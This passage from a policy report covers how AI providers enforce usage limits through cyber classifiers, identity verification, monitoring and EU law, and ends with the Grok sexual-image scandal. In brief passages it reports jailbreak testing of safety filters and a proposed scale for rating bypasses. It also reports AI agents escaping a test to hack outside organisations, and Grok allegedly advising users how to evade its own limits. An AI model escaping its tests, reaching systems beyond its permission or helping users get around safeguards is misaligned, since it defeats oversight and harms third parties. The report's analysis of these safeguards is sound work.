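| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by attacking it | Blocks it, because the answer depends on who is asking |
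| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allows much of it but blocks a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying an attack afterwards | Means to allow it, but blocks some by mistake |

Anthropic sets the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. It calls this precaution a "safety margin" and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

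Professionals whose work falls in the blocked groups can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October. Defense Access is open to individuals, who show a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission. They must provide evidence such as professional certifications, public credit for finding a flaw or a redacted test report, and can enrol up to 75 people. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people per organisation, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application for that tier "in collaboration with the US government". All three tiers include Mythos and still forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference.

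A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In October, Anthropic published reasons it might reject an organisation, including a risk that local law could compel the organisation to share its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. The current version of the page omits the list, so applicants now know less about why they were rejected.

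In August, Anthropic added a way to use Mythos without vetting every user. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from letting people instruct the model directly. Its Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos on a customer's own code and returns only a list of flaws and suggested patches. This helps a company that wants its software fixed, but not the hospital engineer, who needs the exploit itself.

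These decisions affect competition between security firms, a concern that Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised in June. A testing firm with Red Team Access can offer work that a rival still waiting for approval cannot. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in two weeks, but says high demand is causing delays.

### Monitoring, suspension and stored conversations

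OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes software that monitors approved customers' API traffic to its specialised hacking models. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may cut off access while it reviews the activity. The cutoff lasts seven days, though a customer can ask support to lift it sooner. If a customer attaches a separate code to each user's requests, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation because of one user's activity.

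A provider needs stored conversations to detect misuse that spans many requests, such as an extortion campaign whose hundreds of requests may each look ordinary. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps requests and answers on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, even for businesses that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

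Business customers objected, and Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in less than three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still makes 30-day retention the default, so the headline overstates the change. Eligible businesses can use Fable without retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic finishes a system that keeps the monitoring data in customer-controlled storage. OpenAI has announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without keeping the text.

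Not storing conversations protects privacy but prevents people from reviewing them later. Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, does not yet support human review of flagged requests, so Anthropic excludes most Bedrock customers from its verification programme, even if they are trustworthy.

### What the law requires

American law leaves most of these steps to the companies. OpenAI bases its extra monitoring on its own Preparedness Framework, under which it rates GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking risk. Anthropic decides which models need 30 days of retention. The government's framework for frontier models is voluntary, and the June export order restricted who could use Fable and Mythos but did not require classifiers or identity checks.

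General AI safety laws come closest to requiring these measures. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so commitments a company publishes can become legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But neither law explicitly requires providers to ask for a passport, suspend an account for seven days or store conversations for 30 days.

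Other laws matter in particular cases. Sanctions forbid a provider from serving certain people, which gives it a legal reason to find out who its customers are. A court can order a provider to preserve data. Laws against hacking punish users who break into a system without permission, but they do not require the model provider to check first that the user has permission.

Most of these checks and filters are therefore anticipatory enforcement. Specialized Access is harder to classify because officials take part in the review and Anthropic doesn't say whether they can veto an applicant.

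### Why most flags are wrong

The companies need several stages because attackers are rare. The earlier arithmetic about a day's requests also applies to accounts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its filter detects 95 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The filter would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 legitimate users, so only about 0.9 per cent of the accounts it flags would belong to attackers.

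The filter correctly clears 99.9 per cent of legitimate users, but more than 99 per cent of its flags are wrong because legitimate users outnumber attackers by about 100,000 to one. Catching all 100 attackers would barely change that share. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 legitimate users.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the provider responds to a flag. Fable passes a flagged request to an older model, so a legitimate user gets a somewhat worse answer. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out 10,000 legitimate users to stop 95 attackers.

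Now suppose employees review each flagged account before the provider restricts it. They identify 80 per cent of the attackers and mistake 1 per cent of the legitimate users for attackers.

| | Filter alone | Filter and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers restricted | 95 | 76 |
| Attackers missed | 5 | 24 |
| Legitimate users restricted | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of restrictions that are right | 0.9% | 43% |
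| Accounts to review | none | about 10,100 |

The reviewers spare about 9,900 legitimate users but let 19 more attackers through. At 20 minutes an account, they need about 3,400 hours. The provider would need 84 full-time reviewers to finish within a week, before a seven-day suspension would have ended anyway. The reviewers would also read the private work of 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Attackers can continue until the reviewers reach a decision, unless the provider suspends everyone in the queue.

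Reviewers can judge flagged requests well only if they have information that the filter lacked, such as the past month's conversations, a verified name or a description of the customer's work. If they read only the flagged request, they will probably make many of the same mistakes as the filter.

Verification alone would still leave most flags wrong. Suppose security professionals account for half of the false alarms, and the provider verifies all of them and exempts them from the filter. False alarms fall to 5,000, but fewer than 2 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. The exemption helps the professionals greatly but doesn't change the filter for anyone else, and an attacker who passes verification gets a more permissive model.

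### Evidence on over-blocking and on the strength of the filters

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure counts both correct and mistaken interventions, including those for requests about biology and chemistry and for suspected attempts to copy the model. It is therefore not a false-alarm rate, although a practitioner quoted by the trade site SecurityBrief US treated it as one. The practitioner said that in testing, legitimate security prompts set off the filter far more often than that, and that routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued flaw, were often enough to trigger it.

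Both reports can be true, because security teams can find a tool unusable even if its filter interrupts few sessions overall. If security staff make up 1 per cent of users and the filter interrupts half of their sessions, they add only half a percentage point to the overall interruption rate.

Anthropic initially restricted biology more heavily, launching Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay the model for everyone else. The safeguards now lower scores only slightly on at least one broader science test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. But that test does not cover security work, where the filters intervene most. OpenAI says only that it expects its API checks to affect a small portion of traffic.

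There is more published evidence on how well Fable's filters resist attack. Testers had found no universal jailbreak by the time of the June order, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. An external partner sent Fable harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable complied with none. That test used single requests, which are easier to screen than long conversations. In other tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

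Anthropic, which ran or arranged much of this testing, said in its June statement that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers through monitoring first, which is why it accepted the commercial cost of storing customers' data.

The June dispute over Amazon's finding also showed that companies and officials had no common measure of how bad a bypass is. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a bypass from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack still needs and how easily others could find the method. A bypass rates zero if existing tools can already do as much, so Amazon's finding would probably rate zero, since weaker models could reproduce it. The scale would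 help officials compare known bypasses, but it would not settle their worry in June that one small bypass might lead to a worse one.

### Open-weight models

None of these checks covers an open-weight model, because its developer cannot ask users for an ID, suspend an account or review a conversation. Developers who want to limit such a model have to change what it learns before they release it.

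Developers can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. In a hypothetical example, a developer's previous model scored 30 per cent on a hacking test. Its new model would score 90 per cent if trained on all the data, but scores 80 per cent without the cyberattack material. Leaving the material out doubles the new model's failure rate from 10 to 20 per cent, but the model still gains 50 of the 60 points it would have gained with all the data.

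The reduction could be that small if hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which the developer will want to keep. The effect of removing the material should still last longer than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the ability, and anyone who can train the refusal away can use it. Missing knowledge has to be taught again, though somebody with the right data could do that without the developer knowing. The removal affects both defenders and attackers, because the developer has no way to give the hospital engineer a more capable version while withholding it from the extortionist.

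American law has limited reach once a model's weights are public, because export rules generally do not cover published technology. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still reduce the risk if they apply at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the supply of advanced chips, since the largest open models need data-centre hardware to run. Another is the moment before an American developer publishes the weights, when the developer is still the only holder to regulate.

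Requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise a First Amendment problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Weights are numbers that come from training and that nobody writes by hand, which makes them look more like machinery than speech. But in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and struck down a licence requirement for publishing it, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

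If weights count as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, shows what protections a licensing system might need. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal and carry the burden of proof. A private letter that takes effect the same evening would not meet that standard. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

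Even a licensing law that survived in court would mostly bind American developers. It could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. Congress could try to forbid American companies from hosting that model or using it in their products. Law-abiding businesses would comply, but an extortionist who had already downloaded the model could still use it.

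## How EU law gives legal effect to a provider's terms

A usage policy in the United States is mainly a contract between an AI company and its customers, but in the European Union it can also change the company's legal duties to them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, divides duties among the companies that contribute to an AI product. A company can avoid one of those duties by clearly ruling out certain uses in advance.

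### Models, systems and providers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The European Commission explains in its Q&A on the Act that a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a model, and Microsoft Copilot, a system built on it.

The Act also uses "provider" more broadly than the earlier sections of this report do. The term covers anyone who develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. OpenAI is therefore the provider of its models, and the homework firm is the provider of its app. A business that uses a system in its work is a "deployer".

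The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Many of these are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and write instructions for deployers.

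Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its own documents. CMS advises businesses to identify that purpose by reading the system's instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

### How a customer becomes the provider

A company can turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one after buying it. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition of the amended text, lists the situations in which another company takes over as provider:

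- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

When a company only rebrands a system, it and the original provider may agree to divide the duties differently. Article 25 does not mention such agreements for the other two situations, so a company that repurposes a chatbot for hiring apparently cannot use a contract to give the provider's role back.

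The original provider is then no longer responsible as the provider "of that specific AI system", but it must cooperate closely with the new one. Since July, Article 25 has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted access for testing. The original provider may still protect its trade secrets.

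The original provider does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The 2024 wording of this exemption mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation. The July amendment described the help in more detail and, in the same paragraph, added the duty to cooperate to the exemption, which made it clearer that a provider can avoid giving any help.

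The exception is oddly drafted because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Read literally, it would release a company that allows high-risk uses but leave one that forbids them as a provider, alongside the customer that broke its terms. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, because the exception goes on to mention only cooperation and documentation.

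Another paragraph of Article 25 contains no exception for forbidden uses. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies a system, model, tool or component used in it. Lawmakers added models to this list in July. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Most open-source suppliers are exempt, but not those that publish general-purpose models.

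A supplier that forbids high-risk uses will probably object that it never agreed to supply a high-risk system. The text is unclear on whether that objection would succeed. The Commission is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to a document published by the Council of the EU.

### The documentation behind a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, makers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to prepare documentation for any company that intends to integrate their models into its own system. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for that company to meet its own duties under the Act. Model makers must also keep more detailed records for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, publish a summary of their training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright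 law.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that the Act requires a model maker to give downstream companies. This includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, its number of parameters, its licence and where its training data came from. The model maker must also disclose "the acceptable use policies applicable", but Article 53 does not prescribe which uses those policies must forbid.

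Makers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for downstream companies or the AI Office unless their models pose a "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models.

### A CV-screening tool, worked through

Suppose a firm in Lyon builds a recruitment tool on a general AI assistant, a finished system with its own interface. Employers upload job applications, and the tool ranks the candidates. The firm sells the tool under its own name. The assistant's terms forbid customers from using it for hiring decisions.

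The Lyon firm is the provider of the hiring tool because it gave the assistant a purpose covered by Annex III, which includes systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The firm has also broken the assistant's terms, but this does not make the assistant's owner responsible for the tool. An employer that buys the tool is a deployer, but one that instead sets up the assistant to rank CVs could become the provider. CMS warns that this may happen to a company that repurposes Copilot for a high-risk use.

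The firm has to document how the tool ranks people, what data it used for testing and what a recruiter should check before rejecting someone. The assistant's owner has some of the facts the firm needs. For instance, the assistant might score the same CV lower when the applicant has a foreign-sounding name. The firm can test for this by submitting 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. But if it finds a gap, it can't tell whether the training data, the assistant's hidden instructions or a filter caused it. It would also have to repeat the test after every update, and it might not know when the assistant has been updated.

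The owner will rely on its ban to refuse help. The firm could reply that a ban on hiring *decisions* does not clearly cover ranking CVs for a recruiter who makes the decision. Ranking candidates is high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, so an owner that wants to be sure of the exception should forbid customers to turn the assistant into any high-risk system. If the terms only required human review of hiring decisions, the firm would have a much stronger claim to the owner's help, because it could follow them and still have a high-risk product.

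If the terms allowed hiring, the firm would still be the provider and would have to write the same documentation. But it could demand the owner's technical documentation and list of known failures, as well as access for testing. If the owner had already measured how names affect the assistant's scores, the firm would have a good argument for seeing the results.

If the owner advertised the assistant for screening job applicants, hiring would be part of the assistant's intended purpose, and the owner would be the provider of a high-risk system. The Lyon firm would become the provider instead only if it rebranded or substantially modified the assistant.

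Many downstream companies build their own system instead of starting from a finished one. A firm that used a model through an API and built the rest itself would be the provider because it developed the system, and there would be no earlier system for the exception to cover. The firm could ask for the documentation that Article 53 requires even if the model's terms forbid use in hiring, though the model maker could still close its account for breaking those terms.

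| What the firm starts from | Provider of the hiring tool | Help the firm can demand |
|---|---|---|
| General system, high-risk uses clearly forbidden | The firm | No cooperation from the original provider; a written supply agreement is disputable |
| General system, hiring allowed | The firm | Technical documentation, known failures, access for testing |
| System advertised for hiring | The original company, unless the firm rebrands or substantially modifies it | The same help, if the firm takes over as provider |
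| Model used through an API | The firm | Documentation of the model and a written supply agreement |

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 places further duties on the makers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the earlier cloud example. The maker must test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company can't meet these duties just by forbidding dangerous uses in its terms, because it has to reduce the risk that people will ignore those terms.

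Article 55 does not specify which safeguards to use, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code for the Commission, and it appeared in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance until official technical standards exist. Others must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories are expected to use safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The Code's examples include removing material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, and training the model to refuse. A company can also release a model in stages, for example by first limiting API access to vetted users. OpenAI and Anthropic use several of these measures against hacking. Under the Code, companies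 can choose the measures that suit the risk, so even signatories don't have to check every user's identity.

The Code's copyright chapter is more direct about contracts, as signatories promise to forbid copyright-infringing uses in their usage policies or terms. Here public authorities did shape the wording of private contracts, though only for companies that agreed to the Code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

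The Act requires the company to reduce the risk, although the company still decides how. Filters and vetting are therefore closer to delegated enforcement in Europe than in the United States.

### Which rules apply now

The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

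- **2 August 2025:** the duties of general-purpose model makers began to apply. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III begin to apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these include systems for employment.
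- **2 August 2028:** the rules begin to apply to high-risk AI that is part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Lyon firm will not have a right to the original provider's help until December 2027, but it can negotiate for help in its contract before then. If it builds on a model, it can already ask for Article 53 documentation.

Different authorities will also supervise the two companies. The Commission oversees model makers, but a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model will mostly deal with national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported in August that only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points by March, seven months after the deadline.

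### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The Commission can demand documents from a model maker, evaluate the model and require the company to correct problems. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

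The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a channel for downstream companies to report model makers. The Lyon firm could use it to complain about poor documentation, and the Commission might learn of problems it could not see in a model maker's own files.

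Public attention has mostly focused on two incidents from the summer. OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

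In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

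The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. If a court disagreed, the Commission could supervise how customers use a model after its release but would have less power over what the developer does with it before then.

### Whether companies can disclaim their duties

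The German AI association KIBV (2026) urged lawmakers in March to prevent large companies from using contracts to shift compliance duties onto smaller providers. Under Article 25, a contract does not strictly shift these duties, because the Lyon firm has the same duties whether or not the assistant's terms forbid its use in hiring. But the ban removes help the firm needs to carry them out, and a small customer is unlikely to persuade the assistant's owner to change its standard terms.

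The owner also gives up little by imposing the ban. The owner must clearly specify the limit, but Article 25 does not require it to look for customers who ignore the limit, so it can keep collecting their fees. The exception does not seem to depend on whether a court would enforce the ban as a contract term. If every large company adopted the same wording, recruitment firms would have to start from a bare model, build their own or do without help.

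The case for the exception is that a clear ban warns the firm before it spends money on a product. The Lyon firm chose to use the assistant for hiring. It deals with the employers, can see the applications and can decide how much the ranking should count, while the owner may not know that the tool exists. Without the exception, the owner might have to give documentation and testing access to thousands of customers who had repurposed its product against its wishes. It might then stop selling to small firms.

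This is a good reason to make the Lyon firm responsible for the tool, but a weaker reason to withhold information from it. The firm is best placed to control how employers use the rankings, but only the owner knows how it built the assistant and which failures it has already found. Sharing a list of known failures would take the owner little effort once it had written one. For models, Article 53 largely separates responsibility from access to information, because a ban on using the model for hiring does not cancel the duty to document it, so the information gap is mainly in finished systems.

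CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that supply chains are often more complicated than the roles in the Act. A hiring tool might use one company's model, another's assistant and a third's software for reading documents. The firm may find that the three companies have different terms and that none of them can explain how the whole product behaves.

The argument about warning also depends on the owner being serious about its terms. If the owner knows that hundreds of its customers are recruitment firms and does nothing, the ban mostly protects the owner. Advertising aimed at recruiters would help a customer argue that the limit was unclear, but the owner's silence might not.

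Lawmakers set a stricter standard for sexual images in the same July amendment. Under its recitals, usage restrictions are one possible safeguard, but a provider's measures should demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. Lawmakers could similarly let a company rely on a ban under Article 25 only if the company took reasonable steps to enforce it. AI companies would then find it harder to use the ban as a mere disclaimer, but they would also have another reason to monitor what their customers build.

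## Changing Grok's image tool to meet national laws

EU lawmakers wrote their July rule on sexual images after a scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk's social network, X, has Grok built in, so the same service could make a picture and publish it. (Both companies now belong to SpaceX.)

In late December 2025, X launched a feature for altering images and videos. A user could reply to someone else's photograph, tag Grok's account and describe a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users soon found that Grok would undress people in images without their consent, mostly women and girls. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk's companies took weeks to get the problem under control.

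X at first held users responsible. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Within two weeks, X had also changed the product.

### Estimates of scale

The most widely cited figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks around New Year, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted. The figure for children is therefore based on about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

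The definition matters more for the larger figure, because the group counted people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit images. It did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many images showed a real person who had not consented. The New York Times made a lower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 200,000 a day.

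Oregon and Virginia sued over the images in November and say that Grok's output victimised millions of people, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The estimates don't establish that many victims, because they count images and one person may appear in many. The lawsuits also cite the campaign group's finding that almost 30 per cent of the images of children it found were still on X a week or more after they were flagged.

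### The limit to paying users

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had contacted X on 5 January and demanded an answer by the 9th, according to The Decoder. No authority had ordered a paywall, so the change was closer to requested or anticipatory enforcement than to delegated enforcement.

A paywall reduces the number of people who can use a function and gives the company a payment record for each of them, but it doesn't screen their requests. A subscriber could still ask for the same picture of the same woman, and X would earn money from his subscription. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. People who didn't pay could also still edit images through Grok's own app and website.

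X argued that the payment record would help hold abusers accountable, but that depends on someone using the record. Dupré reports that xAI sends tips about AI-generated abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The center has said that more than 90 per cent of these tips are useless because they almost always lack key information. If an abuser paid with a stolen card, the record would also identify the wrong person.

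### The block on edits of real people

On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to subscribers too. The next day, Ofcom (2026) called the change "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

Unlike the paywall, this measure restricts which images the tool will produce. Software can check the uploaded photograph for a person, the prompt for a request to remove clothing and the finished image for bare skin. But the law usually depends on consent, which none of these checks can detect, so X had to base its technical rule on clothing instead. As a result, the tool refuses a swimwear designer's request even when the model has agreed to the edit, and it may allow a degrading picture of a fully dressed woman. The software will also make the kinds of mistakes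 described in the cybersecurity section.

Outside tests soon showed that the block covered only part of Grok. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot, and often told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) in mid-January, and for 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in a second round at the end of the month. The reporters chose their own prompts and the samples were small, so the drop may not reflect a better filter. Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such images, but users could still make them in a private chat and post them elsewhere.

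A block on new images also doesn't remove old ones. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. In their November lawsuits, Oregon and Virginia allege that Grok can still make sexual images without consent and advises users on getting around its limits. No court has yet tested these allegations.

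### Blocking by location

X also said in January that it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where this is illegal. The block covered both Grok's public account and the version of the chatbot inside X.

To block by location, the server looks up which country a request's internet address is in and blocks the request if that country is on a list. The company's lawyers determine what each country's law forbids so that the company can decide which countries to list. A user can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes the request through a computer in another country.

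The larger weakness is that the block depends on where the user is, and the person in the picture may live elsewhere. Suppose a man in a country with no such law asks Grok for an image of a woman in Leeds. Grok makes it because his location is permitted. X can hide the post from British users, but the woman's relatives in Canada can still see it, and anyone who sees it can save a copy and send it to her employer.

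British law partly accepts this result. When Ofcom opened the case, it said that platforms can protect people in the UK without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the content (statement reprinted in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). That approach makes sense for material that harms the people who view it, but it protects the woman in Leeds less well, because much of the harm to her comes from other people seeing the images.

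### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once X knows about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site, but it says the legal threshold for this is high.

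The Act covers X because users share content with each other there. It largely leaves out a chatbot that makes an image for one person. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although it was considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule on age checks for pornography. Two other laws fill part of this gap. Since 6 February, it has been an offence in Britain to create or request an intimate image of a person without their consent. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating how X and xAI used personal data and whether they built in appropriate safeguards.

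By late 2026, Ofcom had not fined X over Grok or even issued a provisional finding. On 14 October, it narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). While gathering evidence, Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could open age-gated pornography in certain conditions. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children without making any findings. Ofcom therefore obtained a specific change to the product, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. X also made commitments to Ofcom in May about hate and terror content.

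Ofcom has reason to move slowly, because the Act entitles X to see the evidence and respond before a final decision, and a rushed decision might not survive an appeal. But the procedure doesn't help the person in a picture while it is under way, and X can keep changing the product that Ofcom is trying to assess.

### The European Commission's investigation

In early January, the European Commission had ordered X to preserve internal documents, and on the 26th it opened its own case. It acted under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to look for "systemic risks" in their services and reduce them. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also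 examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report on Grok's functions before launching them.

That last duty may be the easiest to enforce, because it is simpler to check whether X sent a report before the launch than to judge whether a filter was good enough. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X could argue that it is a separate service.

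The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover under the DSA. In early December, Vergnolle described the Grok case as still undecided and noted heavy American pressure on the EU to enforce the DSA less. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved a compliance plan from X in July, but that plan seems to belong to an older case in which the Commission had already found violations.

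### American states and national blocks

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on the 16th. He demanded that the company stop creating "digitized sexually explicit material" of minors, or of adults who had not consented, according to Engadget's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*. The phrase comes from a section of California's Civil Code on sexual deepfakes. The letter is a warning, and Bonta would need a court to impose penalties. In late November, The Record mentioned only that he had announced the investigation in January, and gave no outcome.

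Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. They allege that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users, and that the companies deceived the public by claiming to have strong protections. To rule on the deception claim, a court only has to compare what the companies said about their safeguards with what the safeguards did, without deciding how good an image filter must be. The states want injunctions, civil penalties and the return of illegal profits.

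The company replied that "protecting children is non-negotiable". It said that the people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. In July, xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok. The company is right that users chose the victims and typed the requests, but a ban in the terms of service did not stop them. X stopped most of the public images within about two weeks once it changed the software, which weakens the argument that nothing could have been done before the launch.

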